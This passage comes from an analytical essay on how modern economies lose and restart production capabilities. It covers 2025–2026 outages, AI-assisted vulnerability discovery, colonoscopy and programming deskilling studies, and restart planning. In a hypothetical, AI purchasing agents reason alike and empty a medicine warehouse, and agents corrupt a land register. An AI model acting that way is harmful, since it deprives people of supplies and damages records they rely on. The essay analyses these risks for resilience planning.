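Most evidence on lost skills comes from societies with simple machines and few written instructions. Some differences from those societies suggest that a modern economy would lose capabilities faster.

A modern factory usually has more suppliers than a Roman pottery did, and many firms keep stocks low and rely on just-in-time deliveries. The potter could dig more clay if a cart failed to arrive, but a factory may have to stop for lack of one part. The factory's machines are also harder to preserve. A carpenter could repair a potter's wheel that had stood in a barn for twenty years, while a computer-controlled machine tool might need electronic parts and software that only its manufacturer can supply.

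Specialisation may also make knowledge more fragile. Ben-Oren and colleagues simulated two populations of 1,000 people. In one, everybody drew on the same knowledge. The other was divided into ten guilds that shared no knowledge with each other. The guilds started with more tools in total, about 3,540 compared with 2,850. After both populations shrank to 200 people, the guilds kept about 5% of their tools, while the unspecialised population kept 30%. Each guild had just twenty people left, so the result is more relevant to rare specialists than to common occupations such as electricians or nurses.

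Other differences should slow the loss of know-how. Modern workers leave drawings, textbooks and recordings, which give their successors a better start, though they can't replace practice. Many trades also have far more practitioners. With 40,000 winders rather than 400, the formula gives 92 years at an exit rate of 8%, so old age would set the limit instead.

Most important, people elsewhere may still have the skill and can teach it, as foreign medical schools did for Cambodians, if the trade has enough customers to be worth relearning. Outside help can also create dependence, which becomes a problem only when the supply stops. Arinyo i Prats and colleagues cite ethnographic records of the Warlpiri of Australia, who relied entirely on factory-made matches to light fires.

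Long supply chains, small stocks and delicate machines mainly shorten the time before modern production stops and the time before it can no longer be restarted. Written records, large workforces and unaffected regions mainly delay the loss of know-how. Estimates based on ancient cases therefore probably overstate how long modern production would continue and understate how long people would remember how to do it. The main exceptions are products that only one or two plants in the world can make, and breakdowns so widespread that no region escapes.

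### Common errors

Output can fall while workers still have their skills, and the most common error is to treat the fall as a loss of skill. A workshop that finishes ten transformers a year instead of forty may only be short of insulating paper. Giving one such workshop materials, wages and an order would show whether its staff can still do the work.

Using one region's experience for a whole country can be just as misleading. Northern Gaul kept its potteries while Britain lost the potter's wheel, and regions can differ in the same way within one industry. Suppose 300 of the 400 winders work in the capital and 25 in each of four distant towns. The national total looks safe, but if travel becomes impossible, each distant town will be at the threshold and will fall below it when one winder leaves.

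Dating the loss of a capability by the latest known artifact usually places the loss too early, and modern records can lead to the same error. A factory's exports may disappear from the statistics in the month the customs office closes, even though the factory is still working.

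## Sudden failures of coordination caused by AI

In the invented transformer industry, the payment system failed on 1 January and never came back. Real systems for paying, logging in and trading also failed in 2025 and 2026, but most were working again within hours or days. AI could make such failures more common or harder to end. Attackers can use it against payment, power, logistics or identity systems. Many organisations can depend on one AI provider that then breaks down. AI agents, which are programs that place orders or change records without waiting for a person, can together disrupt a market even if each works properly.

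### Attacks and precautionary shutdowns

In October 2026, AI helped researchers find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used to run websites. Eadicicco and Ziady (2026) report in *Websites shut down globally after AI finds flaw* that the flaws could affect 70% of the world's sites. Most of the disruption that followed came from defenders switching off their own systems.

News of the flaws leaked on 20 October, and PHP's maintainers brought the fix forward by a day. The EU's cyber agency told organisations that couldn't install it in time to take their sites offline. *Governments across Europe take sites offline over PHP security flaws* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists many that did, including French prefectures, Finland's government web services, numerous Dutch hospitals and the Port of Rotterdam.

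The shutdowns mainly interrupted two coordinating functions, public information and proof of identity. DigiD, the login for Dutch government services, was closed for most of 21 October but back that evening (Nieuws.nl, *Website DigiD weer toegankelijk*, 2026). The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, finished its emergency maintenance at 00:30 UTC on 22 October (EconoTimes, *Wikipedia Outage Reports Top 3,000 During Wikimedia Security Work*, 2026). A few sites took longer. The Dutch data protection authority was still offline on 22 October, and a hosting company was restarting its systems step by step (PowNed, *Geen 'actief misbruik' van PHP-lek volgens NCSC, diverse websites toch nog offline*, 2026).

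Most people could wait a day to file a form, which limited the harm from the outage, but some users could not wait as long. Dagblad010's *Diverse websites weer online na beveiligingslek in PHP* (2026) describes how a charity that fulfils last wishes still could not open its digital schedule at about seven in the evening. A printed copy of the week's appointments would have been an adequate fallback.

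Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the PHP2Shell episode was a real emergency or an overreaction. The evidence from October doesn't settle the question. As of 26 October, SC Media UK knew of no public report of a successful attack on a real organisation (*PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*). Decoy servers had recorded more than 50,000 attempts, and one researcher saw 35 succeed on decoys he had made easy to attack. The head of the security firm Trail of Bits said his company had an unreleased attack that worked against ordinary servers. The lack of reported successes against real organisations that week could mean that the flaws were hard to exploit, or that operators repaired their servers before many attackers had learned how to exploit them.

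Going offline for a day can still be sensible. Risky Business reported that a hospital in the US Virgin Islands had been offline for nearly five months after a ransomware attack, which nobody has linked to AI. If every day offline does a hospital the same harm, going offline for one day is worthwhile whenever it removes at least a 1-in-150 chance of a five-month rebuild. The case for going offline is much weaker at a site that can install the repair in ten minutes.

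Defenders may also have very little time. Attackers began using a flaw in WordPress, a program for building websites, about 90 minutes after its developers published the repair in July 2026 (UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026)). An Amazon security executive says that this gap is shrinking because AI makes it cheaper to turn a published repair into a working attack (quoted in MoveTheNeedle.news' *PHP security flaws force a global reckoning over website shutdowns* (2026)).

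The small group that maintains PHP, which a large part of the web depends on, was much slower. They had seen early signs of one flaw in 2024, but the repair was delayed because they had too few specialists and repeatedly failed to agree. The PHP Foundation, which pays some of the developers, called this "a structural failure" and has begun letting its security team decide by majority.

The PHP shutdowns did not test payments, power or freight in the same way. A port can unload ships while its website is down. An attack on the systems that run such services would draw on different reserves:

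| Function | Buffer | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Notes in circulation; trust between regular customers | Cash, offline card payments, written IOUs |
| Electricity | Fuel for standby generators | Crews who can operate switches by hand |
| Freight | Stock in shops and warehouses | Telephone orders and paper manifests |
| Identity | Deadlines that can slip | Staff who check documents in person |

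A precautionary shutdown probably lasts hours or days. If attackers have damaged the systems, the hospital's experience makes weeks or months a better guess.

### One provider behind many organisations

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed on the same morning in the United States. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) says some Grok services were down for up to three and a half hours. The times in Monitor's Slovenian report, *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), show that Claude took just under three hours to recover and ChatGPT a little over two. Users also lost Google's Gemini for about half an hour. The same report says that daily life went on, although programmers had to write their own code again.

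These AI services mostly coordinate work inside organisations, such as drafting, coding and answering customers. Some of this work can wait a few hours, which gives organisations a buffer when a service fails. They can also fall back on a second provider or on people who can still do the job, though such people become harder to count on as staff rely more on AI.

A second provider helps much less if it shares a hidden dependency with the first. If two providers are each down for 0.5% of the year, or about 44 hours, and their failures are independent, both will be down at once for only about 13 minutes a year. If a fifth of each one's downtime comes from a data centre they share, that rises to about nine hours. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said that a fault at its Memphis computing centre had also affected "compute partners". Nobody has confirmed that the three companies' outages had a common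 cause, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether they were a coincidence.

A larger shared failure occurred in October 2025, when Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud company that rents out computing power and storage, had a major outage. The Casualty Actuarial Society cites an estimate that it affected over 70,000 organisations. AWS says its engineers found the source within 50 minutes, but the disruption lasted up to 12 hours according to the Society and 15 according to Coyer and Alafriz's *AWS Outage Shows Vendor Dependency Risks* (2025). Parametrix's *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025) estimates that US companies lost $500–650 million.

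In November 2026, a Microsoft outage disrupted police departments, schools and governments, and also affected OpenAI (Haranas, 2026, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*). An outage at a cloud company can therefore interrupt AI companies' services. Estimates of insured losses range from $100 million to $700 million (Howard, 2026, *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M*).

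| Event | Length | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, October 2025 | 12–15 hours | $500–650 million for US companies |
| Coinbase, May 2026 | 7–10 hours | No estimate |
| Four AI services, September 2026 | Half an hour to 3½ hours | No estimate |
| PHP shutdowns, October 2026 | Mostly under a day | No estimate |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Within 12–14 November | $100–700 million insured |

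CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026) reports that the Microsoft outage and other recent outages cost the United States more than $6 billion. At roughly $30 trillion a year, the US economy produces that much in under two hours. Some of the work was presumably delayed rather than lost.

Repairs take longer when people have to do them in person. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and technicians had to visit many of them. An AI provider can usually repair its service centrally, so a purely technical outage should last hours or a few days. An outage caused by a bankruptcy, a court order or the destruction of a data centre could last much longer. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that dependence on a few AI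 providers could threaten the whole financial system, especially if banks can't switch quickly to another provider.

### AI agents that disrupt each other

The AWS outage of October 2025 began when two automated systems tried to update the same data at once. Engineers had to correct the result by hand. Both systems were ordinary programs rather than AI agents, but agents with permission to change shared records could make conflicting updates in the same way.

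AI agents could also do damage by reasoning alike. Suppose a hundred pharmacies each buy 50 boxes of a medicine a week from a wholesaler that holds 15,000 boxes, enough for three weeks. When news of a factory problem arrives, each pharmacy's purchasing agent orders four extra weeks' supply. The first sixty orders, at 250 boxes each, empty the warehouse. The other forty pharmacies get nothing, although no medicine has disappeared. As with the key workers in Blanchard and Kremer's model, each agent has good reason to act early if it expects the others to. A limit on each order would give the wholesaler time to find another supplier.

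A financial market could lose its ability to set prices that people will trade at. The Bank of England committee also worried that firms using similar AI models could take similar positions and then all sell at once. The fall in American share prices on 6 May 2010 suggests how long such a disruption might last. Prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Automated trading made the fall worse, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Trading halts and the delay before a trade becomes final serve as the buffer, and cancelling trades is the fallback.

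Errors in records can last longer because they may go unnoticed. If agents corrupt a land register for two hours, its staff can restore that morning's copy and re-enter a few sales. If the errors build up for six weeks, restoring an old copy would also erase six weeks of genuine sales, so clerks would have to check each sale against paper or a separate log, which could easily take months. The buffer against this is a history of changes that the agents can't alter.

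There is little direct evidence on sudden coordination failures caused by AI. Haranas attributes the biggest cloud outages of 2026 mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) gives a similarly ordinary explanation for the failures that November. AI agents may cause serious disruptions in future, but any estimate of how often would be a guess.

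### Payments down for three days, ninety days and three years

The transformer workshops have enough insulating paper for nine weeks, enough cash to pay wages for twelve weeks, and enough copper and oil to last much longer. Suppose, as before, that imports stop whenever the payment system stops, but that this time the payment system starts working again.

| Interruption | Output loss | Restart loss | Know-how loss |
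|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | None | None | None |
| 90 days | About 3 transformers | None, since the insulator maker can last 8 months | None |
| 3 years | About 113 of 120 transformers | After 8 months without imported insulators, or 2 years with them | None yet; 163 to 315 of 400 winders remain |

A three-day interruption would hurt other businesses immediately. A café that takes only cards would lose three days' sales and have to throw away its milk. Shops that take cash could keep trading until their customers run out of it. If households hold 100 in notes on average and spend 25 a day on food and fuel, their cash lasts four days, or longer if shops return the notes through wages, as Irish shops did during the bank closure of 1970. The interruption would therefore cause mostly small output losses in some trades, and no restart loss except in businesses already close to failure.

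At ninety days, output loss spreads to manufacturers that use imported materials. The workshops stop in the tenth week and lose nearly four weeks' production. Doubling the paper would reduce the loss to less than one transformer. Smaller firms with less cash could close for good, and if one of them is a sole supplier, its customers suffer a restart loss too. The Virgin Islands hospital was offline for more than ninety days and was still recovering, with around 85% of its staff able to access patients' electronic records again.

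A payment system that keeps running with records nobody trusts is much more dangerous than one that is down with its records intact. Ireland's experience suggests that a country can survive ninety days without banks, but the Irish knew what they had in their accounts. If an attacker or a faulty AI agent had scrambled the balances, a publican could not have judged whether a customer's cheque was good.

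A three-year payments failure would be different, because people would not wait that long for the old system to return. They would use foreign notes or barter, as Russian firms did in the 1990s, and a functioning government would issue new money. Payments could stay broken for three years only if whoever should replace the system had also failed. Even then, the workshops would keep well over the threshold of 25 winders. They would also have 12 to 24 of their 30 testers, and they need five.

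A rarer skill could disappear in that time. If the country had started with only twelve testers and 30% a year were leaving, the number would fall to five in just under three years. At that exit rate, a three-year interruption can end a trade only if the trade began with less than about two and a half times the number of people it needs. At 8% a year, it would have to begin with less than 1.3 times the number it needs.

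### What would have to persist

The outages of 2025 and 2026 ended before most firms had used up their stocks or anyone had a reason to leave their trade. Engineers alone could not remove the causes of the longest ones. Millward's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026) reports that internet traffic in Iran fell almost to zero on 8 January and stayed there, apart from two brief restorations, until a stronger recovery began on 27 January. Traffic fell below 1% of its earlier level on 28 February as military strikes on the country escalated. Cloudflare, which measures internet traffic, attributed the cuts largely to filtering. During the same conflict, drones struck an AWS data centre in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire.

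Transformer-winding know-how would be lost only if workshops stayed closed long after payments resumed. Even if winders left at 30% a year while payments were down and 8% a year afterwards, the workshops would have to stay closed, with nobody training, for another 23 years before too few winders were left. Winders leave the trade because they have no work, so restoring payments won't keep them if the insulator maker is gone and customers have bought transformers abroad. AI could start this decline by breaking the payment system, but the loss would depend on what people failed to rebuild over the following two decades.

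A long queue for repairs could extend the first stage. If fifty specialist teams each need a month to rebuild an organisation's computers, they can restore fifty damaged organisations within a month. If an attack damages 600, the last waits a year, even though each repair is no harder. This is one way AI could turn many three-day problems into something closer to the three-year case, since it can help attackers reach more targets much faster than anyone can train repair teams. AI may also speed up the repairs, and no outage so far has tested which effect is larger.

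### Will failures cascade?

People who expect a cascade point to how quickly one fault can spread. On 7 May 2026, a cooling failure in a single AWS data hall stopped nearly all trading on Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange. InfoQ's *Coinbase Postmortem Reveals How a Localized AWS Failure Triggered a Multi-Hour Trading* (2026) explains that the software matching buyers with sellers depended on the affected zone, and that failures in Coinbase's messaging systems prolonged the recovery. A researcher quoted by Stanciuc feared that AI would let attackers exploit the PHP flaws "instantly, on a large scale". Coyer and Alafriz found that contracts and insurance gave companies little relief from the 2025 outage, partly because policies often pay only after a waiting period.

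In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. They call for institutional reform and consider societal resilience the most neglected defence.

A simple model shows where these views part. Suppose each organisation that fails causes k others to fail, on average. If k is below 1, one initial failure leads to

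total failures = 1/(1 − k)

Suppose each organisation has twenty business customers that depend on it. If 2.5% of them have no working fallback, each failure causes 0.5 more on average (k = 0.5), and one initial failure leads to a total of two. At 4.5%, k is 0.9 and the total is ten. At 5% or more, the formula no longer applies, and failures can keep spreading until no vulnerable organisations are left. Someone who thinks k is near 1 should therefore expect a catastrophe eventually, while someone who thinks it is 0.5 should expect expensive nuisances. Near the threshold, a small improvement in fallbacks prevents many failures, which is a good argument for resilience even if the pessimists are right about k.

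The Coinbase outage supports the view of Kapoor and his co-authors. Customers could not trade for close to seven hours according to Quartz (2026), or nearly ten according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Reliability fail*. But *Reliability fail* identifies no other company that had a global outage from the same fault, and it reports that a few infrastructure companies were moving work to a healthy region. Much of the damage came from Coinbase's own design, which it could have changed beforehand.

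The PHP emergency is less reassuring. Organisations that change slowly may be slow to adopt AI in harmful ways, but they will also be slow to defend themselves. PHP's maintainers took about two years to agree on a repair, while the attackers of WordPress needed an hour and a half. Resilience against such attacks depends on preparations made long before anyone finds the flaw, such as spare repair teams, paper schedules and the authority to switch a system off.

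## Gradual loss of human skill through reliance on AI

When an AI service goes down, people can take over only if they can still do the work. They can lose that ability over many years without anyone noticing, because output may keep rising. AI does the routine tasks that beginners used to practice on, so employers need fewer beginners, and the experts who learned without AI eventually retire. The loss becomes obvious only when the AI stops working or makes a mistake that nobody catches.

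The invented glassworks lost its output first and its know-how a generation later. With AI the order can be reversed, since know-how can disappear while production is still growing. Counting the goods produced would therefore give no warning, but other measurements could:

| Step | What to measure |
|---|---|
| AI takes over routine work | Hours people spend doing the task themselves |
| Beginners learn less | Trainees' test scores with the AI switched off |
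| Employers train fewer people | New trainees per year compared with retirements |
| Experts retire | Ages of the people who can work and teach without AI |
| The AI fails | Output without AI as a share of normal output |

### How much work AI has taken over

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to the company's share prospectus, cited in Montoro's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line. Claude also "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026).

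These figures don't show that the engineers have stopped practising. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If people wrote 10% of that, they would still be writing over 4.5 times the full daily amount from 2024. Code written by people would fall below that amount only if Claude's share passed about 98%. As Montoro points out, the prospectus doesn't define a contribution, so the two figures may not measure the same thing.

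*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey of developers, comes closer to measuring practice. It compares how they rated 26 activities and experiences when programming with and without AI. With AI, they reported spending less time searching documentation, stepping through code with a debugger and talking through problems with colleagues. They also reported more often losing track of what their code was supposed to do. But they reported practically no change in how much they found and fixed bugs or solved hard problems on their own, though the result for hard problems held only by a narrow statistical margin. The survey can show that some ways of learning became less common, but not that the developers' skills got worse.

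AI can also break up the groups in which people learn. The website decomp.dev tracked hobbyists' progress in rebuilding the source code of video games from the finished programs. One game could take several volunteers years. In October 2026 the administrator announced that the site was closing because AI had broken "the community aspect" of the work. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reports that people were using AI to finish other people's projects separately, and that the administrator could no longer keep track of which projects humans were leading. The site's progress bars had once motivated volunteers, but AI users were now racing to raise the numbers.

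Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index* explains that decomp.dev closed only its public index, which dated from 2024. People can still rebuild games, and with AI they do it much faster. The closure is evidence that beginners have fewer companions and less reason to learn the craft by hand, but there is no sign yet that experienced hobbyists have forgotten it.

### Doctors with the AI switched off

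The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. It came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the results of colonoscopies that 19 doctors performed without AI before and after the system was introduced.

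In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, on days when the AI was off, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

These doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they are unlikely to have forgotten within three months how to find an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. That would be a change of habit, which practice might reverse.

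Part of the fall may have had causes other than AI. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled. The five women among the doctors accounted for about two-thirds of the shortfall in patients with adenomas. They had started with a much higher detection rate than the men, and an unusually high rate may drop by chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per patient barely changed.

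On days with AI, doctors also found adenomas in a smaller share of patients (25.3%) than before the centres introduced AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. If the pattern is real, the centres' doctors lost some of their skill without getting better results with AI.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, tested what happens once the AI is gone altogether. Thirteen Norwegian doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, and performed 5,013 colonoscopies in all. This table gives the share in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

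| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before. But the margin of error for the experienced doctors allows for a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the trial can't rule out a loss almost as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were also gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden some loss. One of them did only 14 colonoscopies in the last phase.

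Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so the loss of skill may fade once people work without AI for a while. In that case, a hospital should expect its doctors to perform worst at the start of an outage.

A three-year Japanese study also found that doctors' results without AI did not decline, and an editorial about it is titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. But doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence about skill after exposure to AI.

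None of this shows a permanent loss. All the doctors in the Polish and Norwegian studies had learned to do colonoscopies before the studies began. To find out whether AI causes lasting harm, researchers would have to follow doctors who trained with it from their first day, then test them after several months without it.

### Learning to program with AI

Reliance on AI puts beginners at greater risk, because a few weeks' practice can't restore a skill they never learned. Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a trial with 52 programmers, most of them junior, for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. The programmers had 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

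The programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others. They finished the task about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The largest gap in scores was on debugging, which people need when AI writes faulty code.

How people used the assistant seems to have affected their scores. Four participants delegated everything to it, finished in 19.5 minutes and scored 39%. Seven asked it only about concepts, took 22 minutes and scored 65%. But participants chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn.

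Participants took the quiz right after the tasks, and Anthropic, which published the trial, says the results don't settle whether such scores predict long-term skill. The assistant used GPT-4o, a much weaker model than those available in late 2026. People who rely on a stronger model may have even less reason to work out what went wrong.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a study in which 55 people programmed with or without AI. Right afterwards, 85% of those who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of code they had submitted, compared with 48% of those who had used it. After 48 hours, the figures were 65% and 45%. The group without AI had worked nearly twice as long on one task, which may explain some of the gap. Remembering a line of code is also a poor measure of programming skill.

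Other experiments gave people AI help with problems and then took it away. In a reading task with 168 participants, those who had used AI solved 76% of the last three problems, compared with 89% for the rest, according to *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026). They also skipped more problems, so some had probably given up rather than lost an ability. A test at the end of one session can't show whether they would have tried harder the next day.

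### Fewer trainees

AI can also change how beginners learn from their colleagues. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) collects 13 accounts of how AI affects junior software developers. In 12 of them, juniors no longer asked seniors about syntax, libraries or how to implement something, because AI answered those questions. They still asked about business rules, project conventions and architecture. Most participants thought learning through AI tended to be shallower.

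Employers may have less reason to hire beginners if AI can do their work, but 13 accounts can't show how common this is. A better test would check whether, within an occupation, hiring of beginners fell relative to hiring of experienced workers after employers adopted AI. It would then make the same comparison over the same period in occupations that AI has barely affected. This would help separate the effect of AI from that of a recession, which can also reduce hiring of beginners the most.

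A simple calculation shows how slowly the damage would appear. Suppose a profession has 1,000 members who each work for forty years, with their ages evenly spread. Every year 25 retire and 25 trainees replace them. If employers halve the intake, the number of practitioners after t years is

N = 1,000 − (25 − 12.5)t

for the first forty years. After that it stays at 500.

| | Now | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
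|---|---|---|---|---|
| All practitioners | 1,000 | 875 | 750 | 500 |
| With at least 20 years' experience | 500 | 500 | 500 | 250 |
| Able to work without AI, if no new trainee learns how | 1,000 | 750 | 500 | 0 |

The number of highly experienced people doesn't change for twenty years, so an employer who watched only that group would see no problem. Halving the intake wouldn't end the profession's know-how, since 500 people is probably well above the practitioner threshold for most trades. The last row is more worrying because if new trainees never learn to work without AI, the know-how disappears after forty years, even if employers keep hiring 25 trainees a year.

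Output could grow throughout. If AI raised output per person by 5% a year, 750 people would produce about twice as much after twenty years as the original 1,000 did. If the AI then failed, and all 750 could still work without it but each produced a fifth less than people did before AI, output would fall to 60% of its original level, or about 30% of what customers had come to expect.

If the profession returned in year 20 to its old intake of 25 trainees a year, it would still lose 25 people a year to retirement, so it would stay at 750 for another twenty years. To grow sooner, it would have to train more people than it did before AI.

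### Can AI teach the skills it replaces?

AI might prevent some of these losses by teaching people. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies. The study used existing records and covered only six doctors, so differences in talent or patients could easily have affected the result. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while they had AI, but after it was removed they were not significantly better than before.

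The design of an AI tool probably affects how much its users learn. *AI Cosmos* (2026) describes an AI system built for learning, whose users learned more in the short term than people with an ordinary AI assistant. The advantage was moderate, about half a standard deviation. This result supports using better teaching tools, but it doesn't show that people learn more with AI than from a good human teacher or from solving problems alone.

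AI may also give people a reason to record what they know. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers and found that some had learned new skills with AI, while others had written down their tacit knowledge as instructions and standards for it. About 37% described taking on work that had previously been beyond them. The written instructions could also help a human successor, but they are meant for an AI that can already program, so they may leave out much of what a beginner needs to know. If AI does the work and is also the only good teacher, an outage stops both the work and the teaching, although people keep what they have already learned.

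### Skills that nobody misses

Many lost skills don't matter. Shen and Tamkin mention accounting software, which freed professionals from raw calculations so they could look for better bookkeeping and tax strategies. They left code-writing questions out of their quiz because an AI query or a web search can easily correct a syntax mistake. A programmer who forgets the exact name of a command is therefore unlikely to harm customers.

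This is a good reply to anyone who wants to preserve every skill that AI replaces. It works less well for debugging, because someone who can't find faults in code can't check the AI's work even when the AI is available. The length of an outage matters too. A hospital can usually postpone routine colonoscopies for three days without much harm, but if it postponed them for three years, some patients would develop preventable cancers.

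A skill that seems obsolete can be part of one that people still need. Stepping through code with a debugger is tedious, and AI can often do it faster, but it may be how a programmer learns to recognise a design that will fail. The experiments so far are too short to show which tedious tasks teach something people will miss ten years later.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the concern from people losing skills to people losing influence over institutions. Governments need people to pay taxes, fight and run offices, and companies need workers and customers. This gives ordinary people some influence, because they can strike, resign or refuse to serve. If AI does most of this work, institutions will have less reason to respond to the public. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if each replacement is sensible on its own and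 the AI does exactly what its developers want, people could eventually lose enough influence to amount to an existential catastrophe.

Such institutions would also have little reason to pay for human training. In Greece, Linear B probably disappeared because nobody wanted the scribes' accounts after the palaces fell. If AI does the work, the employer could survive and still have no use for the human skill.

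*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* estimates that this outcome is about ten times less likely than a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI or by a few people seizing extreme power. It also argues that handing decisions to AI could be good if the AI shares human aims, since humans are often selfish and incompetent, and that people might be able to deal with the problems as they emerge.

Others expect people to keep their income, and some influence, by owning shares in AI companies or taxing them. That could work for a long time, but only if governments keep enforcing those claims when they no longer need the people who benefit.

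*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. An interruption might restore people's influence, because institutions would need their work again. But it would help much less if the last people who could do the work had already retired.

Dealing with problems as they emerge depends on noticing them in time. In the invented profession, output could double in twenty years while the number of people able to work without AI fell by half. Someone would have to switch the AI off and test people to discover the decline, and an organisation that is doing well has little reason to do that.

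## Planning to preserve and restart production

Preparing for a breakdown costs money in years when nothing is wrong, so planners have to choose which capabilities to protect. The work that follows has a rough order, because a buffer or a trained team is of little use where nobody can telephone, buy fuel or pay wages.

| Step | Main cost | Alternative | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank capabilities by harm and time to rebuild | Staff time | Protect whatever failed last time | A supplier nobody had listed stops production |
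| Restore basic coordination first | Radios, cash, guards, reserved fuel | Let each firm make its own arrangements | Workers and materials are available, but nothing moves |
| Hold buffers of what fails soonest | Storage, spoilage, money tied up | A second supplier or a substitute | Stock has expired, or runs out early |
| Keep teams in practice | Wages for work that customers may not need | Let the team go and retrain later, or borrow foreign experts | Delays, rework and a rising average age |
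| Record processes and test the records | Experts' time and the materials that newcomers waste | Longer apprenticeships | Newcomers have to ring an expert |
| Rehearse restarts | Lost production and some risk of damage | Simulations and discussion exercises | The drill works only with outside help |

### Ranking capabilities

A simple measure of what a loss would do is

total harm = h × (T − B)

where h is the number of people harmed in each week without the capability, T is the number of weeks needed to restart it, and B is the number of weeks that the buffer lasts. In this invented example, all three capabilities fail on the same day:

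| Capability | Harmed per week | Buffer | Time to restart | Total harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinfecting drinking water | 400 | 3 weeks | 13 weeks | 4,000 |
| Making a common antibiotic | 100 | 10 weeks | 70 weeks | 6,000 |
| Rebuilding large transformers | 30 | 40 weeks | 140 weeks | 3,000 |

Losing the antibiotic does the most harm in total, but the water becomes unsafe first. An extra week's stock of disinfectant prevents four times as much harm as an extra week's stock of the antibiotic. If the two stocks cost about the same, the planner should buy disinfectant first. For the antibiotic, shortening the restart would probably be better than adding stock, since halving the restart time would spare 3,500 people.

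The formula treats each capability separately, which can make the ranking badly wrong. If the waterworks depends on one old transformer, the ability to rebuild transformers should rank much higher. Asking each supplier what would stop its own work is tedious but catches many of these dependencies.

### Coordination before factories

Communication probably has to come first, because officials can't direct fuel or guards to the right places without it. Security and fuel follow closely. Payment can wait a few days if people have cash, but workers will eventually stop turning up if they can't buy food. A government can pay wages in notes and guarantee to buy essential goods, which also gives suppliers less reason to hold out for a better offer.

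Reserving fuel for essential services costs little and can keep them running much longer. Suppose a town has 8,000 litres of diesel and expects no deliveries. Its water pumps, hospitals and telephone exchanges use 1,000 litres a day, and everyone else would use 3,000. The diesel lasts two days if anyone can buy it, and eight if the town reserves it for essential services. But somebody has to refuse fuel to bakers and bus companies, and may not know which of them the hospitals depend on.

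Britain has a published plan for restoring its electricity grid in sequence. Under a UK government standard, the grid operator, NESO (the National Energy System Operator), must by 31 December 2026 be able to restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours of a total blackout, and all demand within five days.

The difficulty is that many power stations need electricity from outside to start. NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Assurance Framework 2026/27* gets round this in five stages:

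1. Selected stations start their generators without outside power.
2. Each station energises a nearby part of the network, which becomes a "power island".
3. Local network companies connect customers to the island in blocks.
4. Other stations take power from the island, start up and join it.
5. Engineers synchronise the islands and join them into regions, then into a national grid.

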